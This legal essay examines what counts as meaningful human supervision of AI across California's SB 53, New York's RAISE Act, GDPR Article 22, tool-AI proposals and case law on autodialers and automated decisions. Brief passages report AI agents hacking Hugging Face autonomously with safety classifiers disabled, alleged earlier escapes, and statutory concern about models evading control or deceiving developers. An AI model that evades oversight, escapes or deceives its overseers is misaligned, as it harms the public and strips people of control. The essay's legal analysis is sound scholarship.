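# What counts as human supervision when the law defines autonomous AI

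## What the word "supervised" decides in law

Human supervision of artificial intelligence means that a person takes some part in what an AI system does, whether before, during or after it acts. The subject has become pressing for lawmakers because of AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions over many steps, using tools or accounts, to reach a goal. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes them as pursuing complex goals "with only limited human oversight". It opens with an example in which Anthropic put its AI model Claude in charge of a small office vending machine. Over a month, Claude chose stock, set prices, sold novelty metal cubes below cost and lost money. If an employee had needed to approve every price, the shop might have lost less, and some laws would have classified the system differently.

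Laws and proposals that restrict autonomous AI often treat a system differently when a human supervises it, so someone has to decide how much human involvement is enough and how good it must be. Most of the hard cases involve rubber-stamping, where a person signs off without any real review.

### What supervision does in a rule

Supervision can serve three purposes in a legal rule, and clicking an "approve" button might satisfy one but not another.

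Some laws exempt decisions from certain rules if a human supervises them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article covers a bank whose software refuses loans unaided, but not one whose loan officer weighs the software's score and then decides. California's privacy regulations and Colorado's AI legislation make a similar distinction, using their own definitions. Such rules give firms a reason to add the cheapest form of human involvement that qualifies.

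Other laws make supervision itself a duty. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. Here, human supervision is part of complying with the rule and does not exempt the firm from it. The duty covers fewer agents than one might expect. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents are "AI systems" under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, which depends on whether the system is a safety component of a regulated product or is used in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. EU lawmakers have also postponed the high-risk obligations until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to agents because developers intend them to run largely without people.

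The last and least familiar use of the word is in defining a harm. Under some statutes, an AI system's act counts as a harm only if nobody was supervising. California's frontier AI law is the leading example.

A stricter interpretation of supervision places a greater burden on firms under all of these rules, but in different ways. It brings more decisions under Article 22, adds to the work that Article 14 requires, and makes more events count as catastrophic under California's rules.

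Engineers and lawyers use roughly the same terms for a person's role in supervising a system. A human in the loop must approve an action before it happens. A human on the loop watches the system, which acts unless that person steps in. A human over the loop sets the goals and limits beforehand and inspects the results afterwards. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or its lack of alerts, instead of checking for oneself. It can make any of these arrangements ineffective even though a person still formally holds the role.

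### California's clause

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, became law on September 29, 2025. It applies to developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk", the Act's central term, as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or engaging in conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that either is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault,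 extortion or theft if a human had done it.

The definition forbids nothing directly, but several duties depend on it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Any frontier developer must report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, normally within 15 days of discovering it, and must not make materially false statements about such risks. If human supervision takes a scenario outside the definition, the developer does not have to plan for it or report it as a catastrophic risk.

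Would any one of the three nouns be enough to do that? Read as ordinary English, the phrase describes conduct that lacks all of them. A flat with no heating, water or electricity has none of the three, and nobody would describe a flat with running water in that way. So oversight alone, or intervention alone, or supervision alone should take the conduct outside this branch of the definition, provided that it was meaningful. (The adjective stands in front of the whole list and most naturally applies to each noun. If it applied only to "oversight", any human supervision would do, however empty.)

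This reading has an odd consequence. Suppose a criminal directs a frontier model through a billion-dollar cyberattack and approves every step. Because the criminal closely supervises the model, the attack falls outside the branch on unsupervised conduct. It also involves no chemical or nuclear weapon, and the model has not evaded its user's control. It would therefore not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, even though the California Legislature's findings list AI-enabled hacking among the dangers that arise from malicious use and malfunction. The drafters treated weapons differently, and there expert-level help to a human is enough.

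A court that disliked this result could hold that "human" oversight means oversight by somebody responsible, such as the developer or a lawful user, but the text offers little support for that reading. The drafters wrote "its frontier developer or user" into the branch on evading control but named nobody in the branch on unsupervised conduct.

The easier way to narrow the escape is probably to settle what "meaningful" requires. The same section of SB 53 defines "affiliate", "deploy" and "property", but not "meaningful", "oversight", "intervention" or "supervision". It also defines an AI model as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", which makes autonomy a matter of degree, while conduct either falls under the clause on unsupervised conduct or doesn't. Somebody will have to decide where on that scale the clause begins to apply, and the statute gives no guidance.

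The nouns may not be interchangeable either. They could be loosely matched to the three positions around the loop, so that a person in the loop intervenes, a person on the loop supervises, and a person over the loop exercises oversight. The Legislature did not make this distinction, but if a court adopted something like it, an operator who set an agent's limits in the morning and read its logs in the evening might have a claim to have overseen a cyberattack the agent carried out at noon. The case would then depend on whether that oversight was meaningful. Another provision of SB 53 requires large developers to address the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", without the word "human". A monitoring program whose alerts nobody reads could be an oversight mechanism in that sense, though it would be hard to call it human oversight.

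Nobody appears to have interpreted the clause authoritatively. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing in the month the bill became law, repeats the wording in its list of definitions. Its background on the technology quotes an international report's description of agents as working "with little to no human oversight". If legislators had that description in mind, a little oversight might still not count as meaningful, but this is weak evidence of what the statute means.

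Commentators have mostly shortened the phrase. Goodwin (2025), a law firm, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* both reduce it to "meaningful human oversight". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* has "without meaningful human intervention", while Fortune (2026) reports that the law covers AI that could "autonomously" carry out serious cyberattacks. These are summaries, not offered as interpretations of the clause, but each would change the test if a court took it literally. A person who watches an attack unfold and does nothing has arguably provided oversight but has certainly not intervened.

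The closest thing to a live case came in July 2026, when agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. According to Arnold and Llerena, Hugging Face described an autonomous agent carrying out the attack end to end. They also write that OpenAI was testing the agents' cyberattack skills internally, and that researchers had switched off the usual safety classifiers for the test. On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, Mission Local reported, even though a cyberattack with no person steering it seems to be exactly what the clause describes.

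The quoted remark gives no reason, but the statute provides one that does not require deciding what counts as supervision. An event is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury, if it causes harm on a catastrophic scale, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Public accounts of the attack describe no deaths and no billion-dollar loss. This is likely to be the usual pattern, because the harm thresholds are so high that officials can decide most incidents without interpreting the words about human oversight.

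In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight". CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* also reports an allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes while assuring the public that it kept the tests under constant oversight. CBS News reports claims of public nuisance and breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which a court could decide without interpreting SB 53. The case still raises a similar question about supervision. OpenAI's staff set up the evaluation and could presumably have read what the agents were doing, but whether that made them overseers of the attack depends on what oversight requires.

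### New York's two versions

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) has had two definitions, and the change of a noun between them matters. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the bill that legislators first passed, uses the term "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damages. One way a model could cause such harm was through conduct with "no meaningful human intervention" that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human committed it.

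The bill named only human intervention, where California's definition uses three nouns, so a person who merely watched would not have taken the conduct outside the bill's definition. The consequences were also heavier than in California, where the definition governs planning, disclosure and reporting. The bill barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the question of human intervention could have helped decide whether a product reached the market.

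The first version also contained a different test of autonomy. Its list of safety incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if the event was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. This test depends on whether a user asked for the behaviour. An agent that carries out a user's request unwatched is not autonomous under this test, though it is under the one about intervention. If the agent does something no user requested, it counts as autonomous here even when an employee is watching closely.

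Neither passage survived the amendments. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal that copied SB 53 nearly verbatim. She signed the original bill in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. They take effect on January 1, 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lowers the casualty threshold to more than 50 people and copies California's phrase about oversight, intervention or supervision word for word. Like California's law, it does not define those terms. Its section on developers' transparency duties contains no equivalent of the original ban on deployment.

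Hochul had complained that the first bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The replacement is, if anything, less specific about human involvement, because it uses three undefined nouns where the first bill used one. In practice, this makes the law easier to escape.

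New York may nonetheless be the first state to define the phrase. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, which might include a rule on meaningful oversight. In California, the bill's authors removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covers, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. The state's technology department may recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "catastrophic risk". That leaves the clause's meaning to enforcement actions, courts and the Legislature.

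### Proposals to keep AI a tool

The same distinction appears in proposals that go much further than either state. Several writers want the law to confine the most capable systems to being "tool AI", which assists people rather than pursuing goals on its own.

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and that developers should not build systems that have all three. They could still build powerful tools that lack at least one. His proposed legal measures include strict liability for systems with all three and more lenient treatment for systems that avoid the combination.

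That scheme relies heavily on autonomy, meaning roughly the ability to pursue goals without much human direction or oversight. A company with a very general and very intelligent system therefore has an obvious way to stay on the permitted side, which is to put a person in charge of it. The proposal must then answer the question that SB 53 leaves open. If a person's formal approval of each step is enough to make a system a tool, the restriction is easy to satisfy and may change little about what the system does. If the approval has to be informed and effective, the restriction could rule out most of what makes agents commercially attractive.

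In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face rank AI agents by how much control the model has. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on the flow of the surrounding program. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use and whether to take another step, and at the highest it writes and runs new code. They argue that risks to people grow as people hand over more control, so they oppose developing agents at the highest level and want reliable human control built into the levels below. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed about 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way and people averted disaster by cross-checking the warning against other systems.

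The ladder sorts systems by what the model decides, so it is hard to place the common arrangement in which an agent writes its own code but must wait for a person to click before each run. The model does everything that the top rung describes, but a person can refuse every step. The officers who caught the error in the 1980 example had other instruments to consult, a reason to doubt the screen and the authority to act on their doubt, which suggests the paper's standard for that person. Requiring a click does not ensure that any of these conditions are met.

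Definitions of agents make the difficulty worse. Gardhouse and colleagues define an agent as a system that works with limited human oversight. Under that definition, enough oversight turns an agent into a tool without any change to the software. If two companies ran identical systems, a ban on autonomous agents could apply to only one of them because its staff oversaw the system less.

### One employee and 1,200 actions

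In a hypothetical case, a company runs an office agent that answers correspondence, pays invoices, updates records and books travel. It proposes 1,200 actions a day, 12 of which (1%) are wrong. One employee with an eight-hour day has to click "approve" on each action before it goes ahead, and can press "stop" at any time to halt the agent. If she takes no breaks and does nothing else, she has 24 seconds for each action.

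On paper she is a human in the loop. If she clicks through proposals as fast as they arrive, she is closer to a human on the loop whose only real power is to stop the system, and automation bias may weaken that power.

Her role would matter differently under each of the rules above. If one of the day's actions turns down a job applicant, the question under Article 22 is whether her click means that the decision was not solely automated. Article 14 would apply to her only if the company used the agent in one of the high-risk areas, and paying invoices is unlikely to be one. SB 53 does not cover a misdirected payment. But if the agent were a frontier model about to take part in a billion-dollar theft, her 24 seconds would be the evidence on whether there was meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. Under a tool-only regime, they would help determine whether the company may run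 the system at all.

There are five main views on how the law should treat her case, and each leads to a different verdict. On the most permissive view, her approval is enough. On the second, she must be able to judge each proposal and change the outcome. On the third, it is enough that she can watch the agent and stop it. On the fourth, the test is whether the agent's behaviour responds to human reasons and whether some person can properly answer for what it does. On the fifth, the law should not use supervision as its test.

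## The view that one human approval is enough

On the most permissive view, an AI system counts as supervised whenever a person has approved what it does, however little thought they gave the approval. An outward act, such as a click or a signature, is enough.

The appeal of requiring only one human approval is mostly practical. A log with names and times can prove years later whether someone approved an action. A company can design its software around the rule and know in advance whether it complies, whereas under SB 53 it has to guess what "meaningful" oversight means. A judge doesn't have to decide whether an employee was paying attention, which even the employee may not know.

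### Precedents in contract and financial law

Definitions of this kind predate AI agents. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law for American states to adopt, defines an "electronic agent" as a program used independently to start an action or respond to records "without review or action by an individual". The phrase ordinarily means that neither occurs, so either one takes a program outside the definition. On that reading, an employee's click would be enough even if she read nothing, because clicking is an action.

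The drafters' comments give an example in which a carmaker's computer orders parts and the supplier's computer confirms the order, so both sides of the deal are automated. If an employee of the supplier reviews, accepts and processes the order instead, only the carmaker's side is automated. Because that employee reviews the order, the example doesn't show whether the drafters would have called the supplier's side automated if the employee had only clicked to approve the order.

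The Act's drafters had little reason to care what counted as human review, because almost nothing depended on it. The Act was meant to remove doubts about contracts that computers make, and it binds the user of the machine whether or not a human reviewed the transaction. Tennessee's version, *Automated Transaction*, lets two programs form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" what they did. A company gained nothing under the Act by adding a sham reviewer, but it could gain a great deal under a law that exempts supervised AI. The Act's definition of an electronic agent is therefore a weak precedent for the view that one human approval is enough.

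The same Act's comments treat clicking "I agree" on a website as a signature, because the customer intends to do something with legal consequences. A court may have to decide whether the customer meant to sign, but it can infer that from the circumstances, and the definition does not require the customer to have read the terms. A formalist would treat approval of an AI agent's proposals the same way, requiring the employee to mean to approve them but not to have studied them.

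European financial law uses a phrase closer to those in the AI statutes. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which an algorithm sets features of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with "limited or no human intervention". The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, uses the same wording in its glossary entry *algorithmic trading*. A trader who clicks to confirm each order might seem to have intervened enough to fall outside the definition.

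The detailed rules suggest that one human approval is not enough. Under the UK version, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, human intervention counts as limited or absent if software makes a decision at any stage of an order, from starting it to carrying it out. On a plain reading, this includes an order where the software chooses the price and a trader clicks "send".

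This test is strict, but it is also formal, since a regulator can apply it without asking how alert the trader was. So a person can accept that the law should depend only on outward facts and still deny that a single click is the right fact to use.

MiFID II is more lenient in its definition of high-frequency trading, a subset of algorithmic trading. According to JWG, a regulatory-research firm, the definition requires, among other things, that the system decide on orders "without human intervention for individual trades or orders". A system that needs a click for each order would therefore seem to fall outside it. This rarely matters, though, because the definition also requires a very high rate of messages, which JWG expected the European Commission to set at an average of at least four a second, and nobody can click that fast all day.

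### Clerks who clicked to launch calls

American law on telephone diallers is the best evidence of what happens when a legal duty depends on a click. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls to mobile phones from an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer, unless the person called has consented. The statute defines an autodialer as equipment that can store or produce numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and dial them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and many courts read this to include machines that dial from a stored list, and asked whether the equipment could dial without human intervention, a phrase that does not appear in the statute's definition.

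LiveVox sold debt collectors a product that fitted this test, the Human Call Initiator, which the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida described in *Pozo v. Stellar Recovery Collection Agency, Inc* (2016). A "clicker agent" saw a dialogue box with a telephone number and clicked to confirm that the system should call it. If somebody answered, the clicker passed the call to a "closer agent", who spoke to the person. A dashboard showed the clicker how many calls were in progress and whether any closers were free, and the system would not launch a call unless a closer was free. LiveVox kept the product on a separate server from its automatic diallers, and it had no feature that would let it dial by itself.

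Eduardo Pozo did not owe the debt that Stellar was trying to collect. Stellar had searched for the debtor's mobile number and found his instead. Its call log showed 46 calls in under two months, though it argued it had made only 17. Pozo said he had told the company six times that it had the wrong man, and he also wrote to it. The calls stopped when his lawyer sent a letter.

The court held that Stellar had not used an autodialer because a clerk had clicked to launch every call. It didn't ask what the clerks knew about Pozo or how long they spent on each click. The court let Pozo's claim under the federal law against harassment by debt collectors proceed because the parties disputed the number and content of the calls.

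The next case against Stellar, *Smith v. Stellar Recovery, Inc* (2017), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, involved two systems that the company had used to call LaKisha Smith. She won on the calls from Right Party Connect and lost on those from the Human Call Initiator. The court called the need for a clicker the "one key factor" separating the Human Call Initiator from autodialers, and pressing the enter key was enough. insideARM, a trade publication for debt collectors, reported that the magistrate judge, whose report the court adopted, had described the click system as "clearly an advanced and efficient method of contacting debtors".

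These rulings support much of what formalists promise. The courts ruled without a trial because nobody could seriously dispute that the clerks had clicked. Firms could also plan around the rule. In another case, according to Manatt's *Human Intervention Means Program Not ATDS, Illinois Court Rules*, the judge noted that LiveVox had designed the product specifically to comply with the statute.

But the click did very little to protect the people who received the calls. In *Schlussberg v. Receivables Performance Management, LLC* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey ruled for a collector that had made 92 calls, all launched through the same kind of system, to a man who owed it nothing. The mistake in these cases was in the data, and a clerk looking at a number on a screen could not have noticed it. At most, the click slowed things down, because each call took a moment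 of somebody's time and none went out unless a person was free to talk. That limit matters where the harm comes from speed or volume. At the office employee's pace of 1,200 approvals a day, a company that wanted a million a day would need more than 800 people.

Courts did not always draw the line as clearly as in the Stellar cases. Phillips's *"Human Intervention" a Question of Fact for Jury* describes a case against Yahoo in which a federal court in California left it to a jury to decide whether the company's messaging platform was an autodialer. In *Radames Duran on behalf of himself and all others similarly situated* (2020), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a business that had sent mass text messages by clicking a "send" button. The court held that the click was "much like flipping an 'on' switch" (quoted by the law firm Severson) and did not amount to dialling.

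That decision can be reconciled with the Stellar cases, because one click released a whole campaign of texts, while Stellar's clerks clicked once for each call. The FCC's staff took a similar view the same year. Its *P2P Alliance Petition for Clarification* (2020) states that a platform is not an autodialer if a person must "actively and affirmatively" dial each number, and that a large volume of messages is "not probative" either way. According to Kelley Drye's *Beginning of a TCPA Clean Up*, the staff added that using such a platform does not evade the statute. The National Law Review's *FCC Bureau's P2P Declaratory Ruling Appealed* reports that six consumer groups challenged the ruling, which came from an FCC bureau rather than the full commission.

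### How the Supreme Court moved the test

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021) made most of this argument unnecessary. Facebook had sent Noah Duguid automatic texts about logins to an account he had never created. The Court held that equipment is an autodialer only if it uses a random or sequential number generator to store or produce phone numbers. Facebook's system did not, so the statute's restriction on autodialers did not apply.

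Manatt's *The Supreme Court's Landmark Decision in Facebook v. Duguid* quotes the Court's observation that "all devices require some human intervention", even if only to program them, and its refusal to work out "how much automation is too much". Troutman's *Months after TCPA ruling, footnote leaves long, troublesome tail* (2021) calls human intervention the "former bedrock" of this area of law. In *David Borden v. eFinancial, LLC* (2022), the Ninth Circuit then held that a company was not using an autodialer when it allegedly used a number generator only to choose the order in which it texted people on a stored list. After these decisions, a firm that dials from a list has much less reason to pay people to click to place each call.

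The decision gives formalists some support, because the Court replaced one outward test with another that depends even less on anyone's state of mind, namely whether a device uses a number generator in the required way. But it counts against the particular test they propose for AI. The justices thought it was hard to sort machines by the amount of human involvement, and their statute let them use a different test. SB 53 and its New York counterpart don't, because the statutory text itself refers to human oversight.

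### Robo-signing and the named signer

The main objection to the formal view is that a person can sign without reviewing anything. The best-known example is the American "robo-signing" affair of 2010, when employees of large mortgage companies were found to have signed foreclosure documents in bulk without checking them. Many of the documents were affidavits, in which the signer swore to personal knowledge of the borrower's debt. One GMAC Mortgage employee testified that he signed as many as 10,000 documents a month. That is fewer than 500 per working day, less than half the number the office employee has to approve.

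Every outward sign of human approval was there, and a rule that looked only for a signature would have passed the lot.

Formalists reply that robo-signing ended because named people had signed the documents. Lawyers could question a signer under oath and show that what he had sworn was false. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other abuses. If software had filed the claims with nobody's name on them, holding anyone to account might have been harder. On this argument, the law doesn't need to check whether each approval was careful, because people who sign their names will take care, or their employers will make sure they do.

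I think this reply proves less than it seems to. The affidavits were damaging because the signers falsely stated that they knew the facts. An employee who clicks "approve" makes no such statement. If the law requires no supervision beyond the click, an employee who approves a proposal unread has complied in full, and a lawyer has no false statement to expose. The law could attach a statement to the button, such as "I have reviewed this action", but courts would then have to find out whether it was true, which again means asking what the employee was doing at twenty to four.

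It is also unclear how much liability the signer adds. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws took the view that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for its results, so the company would answer for a misdirected payment whether or not anyone approved it. Approval adds a person to blame, who is probably an employee with no say over how many proposals she has to handle. A formalist could answer that the company does have a say, and will hire enough reviewers to avoid paying for mistakes. That seems plausible for invoices, where the company can cover the loss, but it is much less reassuring for catastrophes on the scale that SB 53 covers.

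### The verdict on the office agent

On this view, the office agent is supervised because no action goes ahead until the employee clicks to approve it, and the log has her name beside all 1,200 actions. It doesn't matter that 12 of them are wrong, and it wouldn't matter if she had read none of them. The company could run the agent as a tool under a tool-only regime. When the agent turns down a job applicant, the view also holds that a human has made the decision under Article 22, although European data-protection authorities reject such token review.

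SB 53 is a harder case for the formalist, who would have to argue that "meaningful" modifies only "oversight". The U.S. Supreme Court made that argument more difficult when it read a phrase about number generators as applying to both verbs before it. A California court interpreting a state law need not follow that reading, but similar reasoning would apply "meaningful" to all three nouns.

The verdict would change if the company let the employee release the whole day's proposals with one click on "approve all". Under the per-call approach in the dialler cases, that click would amount to flicking a switch, and the actions would be unsupervised. This is awkward, because an employee who clicks 1,200 times without reading anything would have supervised every action, while a colleague who spends nearly five minutes on each of the 100 riskiest proposals and then releases the other 1,100 together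 would have supervised only 100.

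## The view that the reviewer must be able to judge and change the outcome

On the second view, a person supervises a system only if she can judge whether its proposal is right, actually does so, and can change the outcome if it is wrong. Stellar Recovery's clerks could decline to click, but they had no way of knowing that Eduardo Pozo was the wrong man, so on this view their clicks were not supervision.

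Europe's data-protection regulators developed this view to decide when human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Versions of it now appear in British, Californian and Colorado law. They are similar, but a company benefits more from employing a careful reviewer in some of these places than in others.

### Article 22 and the token reviewer

The literal meaning of "solely" in Article 22 supports the formalists, since software alone does not make a decision that needs a human click. The regulation's preamble also supports them slightly, because one of its examples of a covered decision is online recruiting "without any human intervention".

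A company has good reason to want the literal reading. If Article 22 applies to a decision, the company may make it only where a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Under two of these exceptions, the person must also be able to contest the decision with a human being, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). On the literal reading, the company could avoid all these requirements by paying an employee to click "refuse" whenever the software refuses.

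European regulators rejected that reading in joint guidelines finished in February 2018, three months before the GDPR began to apply. They wrote that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. For human involvement to count, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

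The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, advised that reviewers need to be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). An employee whose manager ranks her by the number of cases she closes may have little real authority to override the system, even if she has it formally. The ICO also wanted firms to look out for reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output.

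Both parts of that last condition matter. If a system is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 99% of the time, so frequent agreement alone doesn't show that a reviewer is rubber-stamping. The ICO was asking for some sign that the reviewer had assessed the output.

### How courts have treated the last human in the chain

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice took an unusual approach to the problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it explained its method only in general terms and argued that it just supplied information, while its customers made the decisions. If that was right, she could not get a full explanation from either company, because the lender didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA hadn't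 made the decision.

The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party, such as a bank, "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores. The judges thought a narrower reading would let companies get around Article 22 by dividing the work among themselves.

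This test differs from the one in the regulators' guidelines, which is about the reviewer. A loan officer with the whole file, proper training and the power to approve the loan would seem to satisfy the guidelines. Under SCHUFA, a court also has to consider how strongly the decision drew on the score, though the Court did not say how strong that reliance must be. If the loan officer refuses nearly everybody with a low score, the score may have been the decision all along. One could reconcile the two tests by saying that a reviewer who forms her own opinion does not draw strongly on the score, even when she ends up agreeing with it. That is probably right in principle, but from outside she looks the same as a reviewer who simply follows the score.

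The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had considered the reviewers themselves in April of that year. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said that employees in a specialist risk team had examined the cases and made the decisions. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal judges did not, and described the human part as little more than a symbolic act. Uber had not explained how qualified the employees were or what they knew, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before deactivating their accounts.

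In the dialler cases, by contrast, a log of clicks was enough for Stellar to win without a trial. Uber could say that people had been involved, and presumably could name them, but the court wanted evidence of what they had contributed. In practice, this puts the burden on the company, the only party that could have kept such evidence.

Uber's later and much larger penalty is less useful for working out how good a review has to be. The Dutch data-protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 in August 2026. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has since stopped the practice. The case began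 when a French human-rights association, La Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator.

The authority found these decisions fully automated, so it did not need to say how thorough a human check would have had to be. That question may now come up in court, because Uber has appealed. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company's policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). If Uber relies on those reviews in its appeal, the judges will have to decide whether they were genuine.

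### Britain puts "meaningful" in the statute

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", which settles the argument about the literal meaning of "solely". Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what does and does not count as meaningful involvement.

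The new articles also make it less important whether a reviewer's involvement counts. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. A British company may now let software decide alone, except in some restricted cases, such as decisions that use health data and other sensitive information. The company must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. A company that can lawfully do without a reviewer has less reason to hire a sham one, though it may still do so to avoid these requirements.

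*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, draft guidance the ICO published in March 2026, lists what makes human involvement meaningful. The reviewer should assess the decision while she can still affect it. She should be able to influence the outcome and have the discretion and authority to change it. She should also have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and should take into account the data and factors behind the decision. The list is not exhaustive, and the ICO expects companies to record how the human took part.

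The ICO applies these criteria to every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have had no human involvement. People's work designing the system does not count either, because they did it before any individual case came up.

In the draft's example of good practice, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a certain number of times, and a human-resources manager looks at the data and decides to issue a warning. This is an easy case because the manager can check the arrival times against a rota. The ICO acknowledges that profiling is harder, because a reviewer may struggle to explain or challenge a prediction that software has made from many pieces of data.

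The guidance may still change. The ICO closed its consultation on 29 May and is keeping the previous version available until it completes the new one (*Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). The law firm Edwin Coe expected a final text later in 2026 (*AI and recruitment*), but the ICO does not appear to have published one.

### What the ICO found in recruitment

The ICO released the draft with a report on how employers use automated tools in hiring. The ICO had spoken to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, all of whom took part voluntarily, according to Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog. Most thought their tools supported human decisions, but the regulator concluded that in practice the tools were often making the decisions.

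In the usual arrangement, described in ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, software scores each applicant from written answers or skills tests. The scores appear on a dashboard, and a hiring manager picks who goes through to the next stage. Employers regarded this choice as meaningful human involvement. But they could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications, and managers seemed unlikely to look at the lowest-scoring candidates.

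In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager can read everybody's answers and was trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, although a human clicked on each one.

That manager had the authority to advance a candidate the software had marked red, the information she needed to do it and some training, but she lacked the inclination, or perhaps the time. She also focused on the green candidates, where the software was least likely to do harm unnoticed. An undeserving green candidate would meet a person at the next stage who might notice the mistake, whereas a good candidate marked red would simply be rejected.

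The ICO concludes that the same hiring round can contain both kinds of decision, with a human decision for successful applicants and an automated one for those rejected. Employers must then either review every candidate properly or treat the process as automated and provide the safeguards. The report cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

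The ICO's sample was small and voluntary, so it can't show how common rubber-stamping is among British employers. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator are probably more careful than most.

### California, Colorado and the same loan officer

California's privacy rules apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in significant decisions about people, such as those on jobs, housing and loans. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses a system's output to make a decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, to review and analyse it along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision, and to have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

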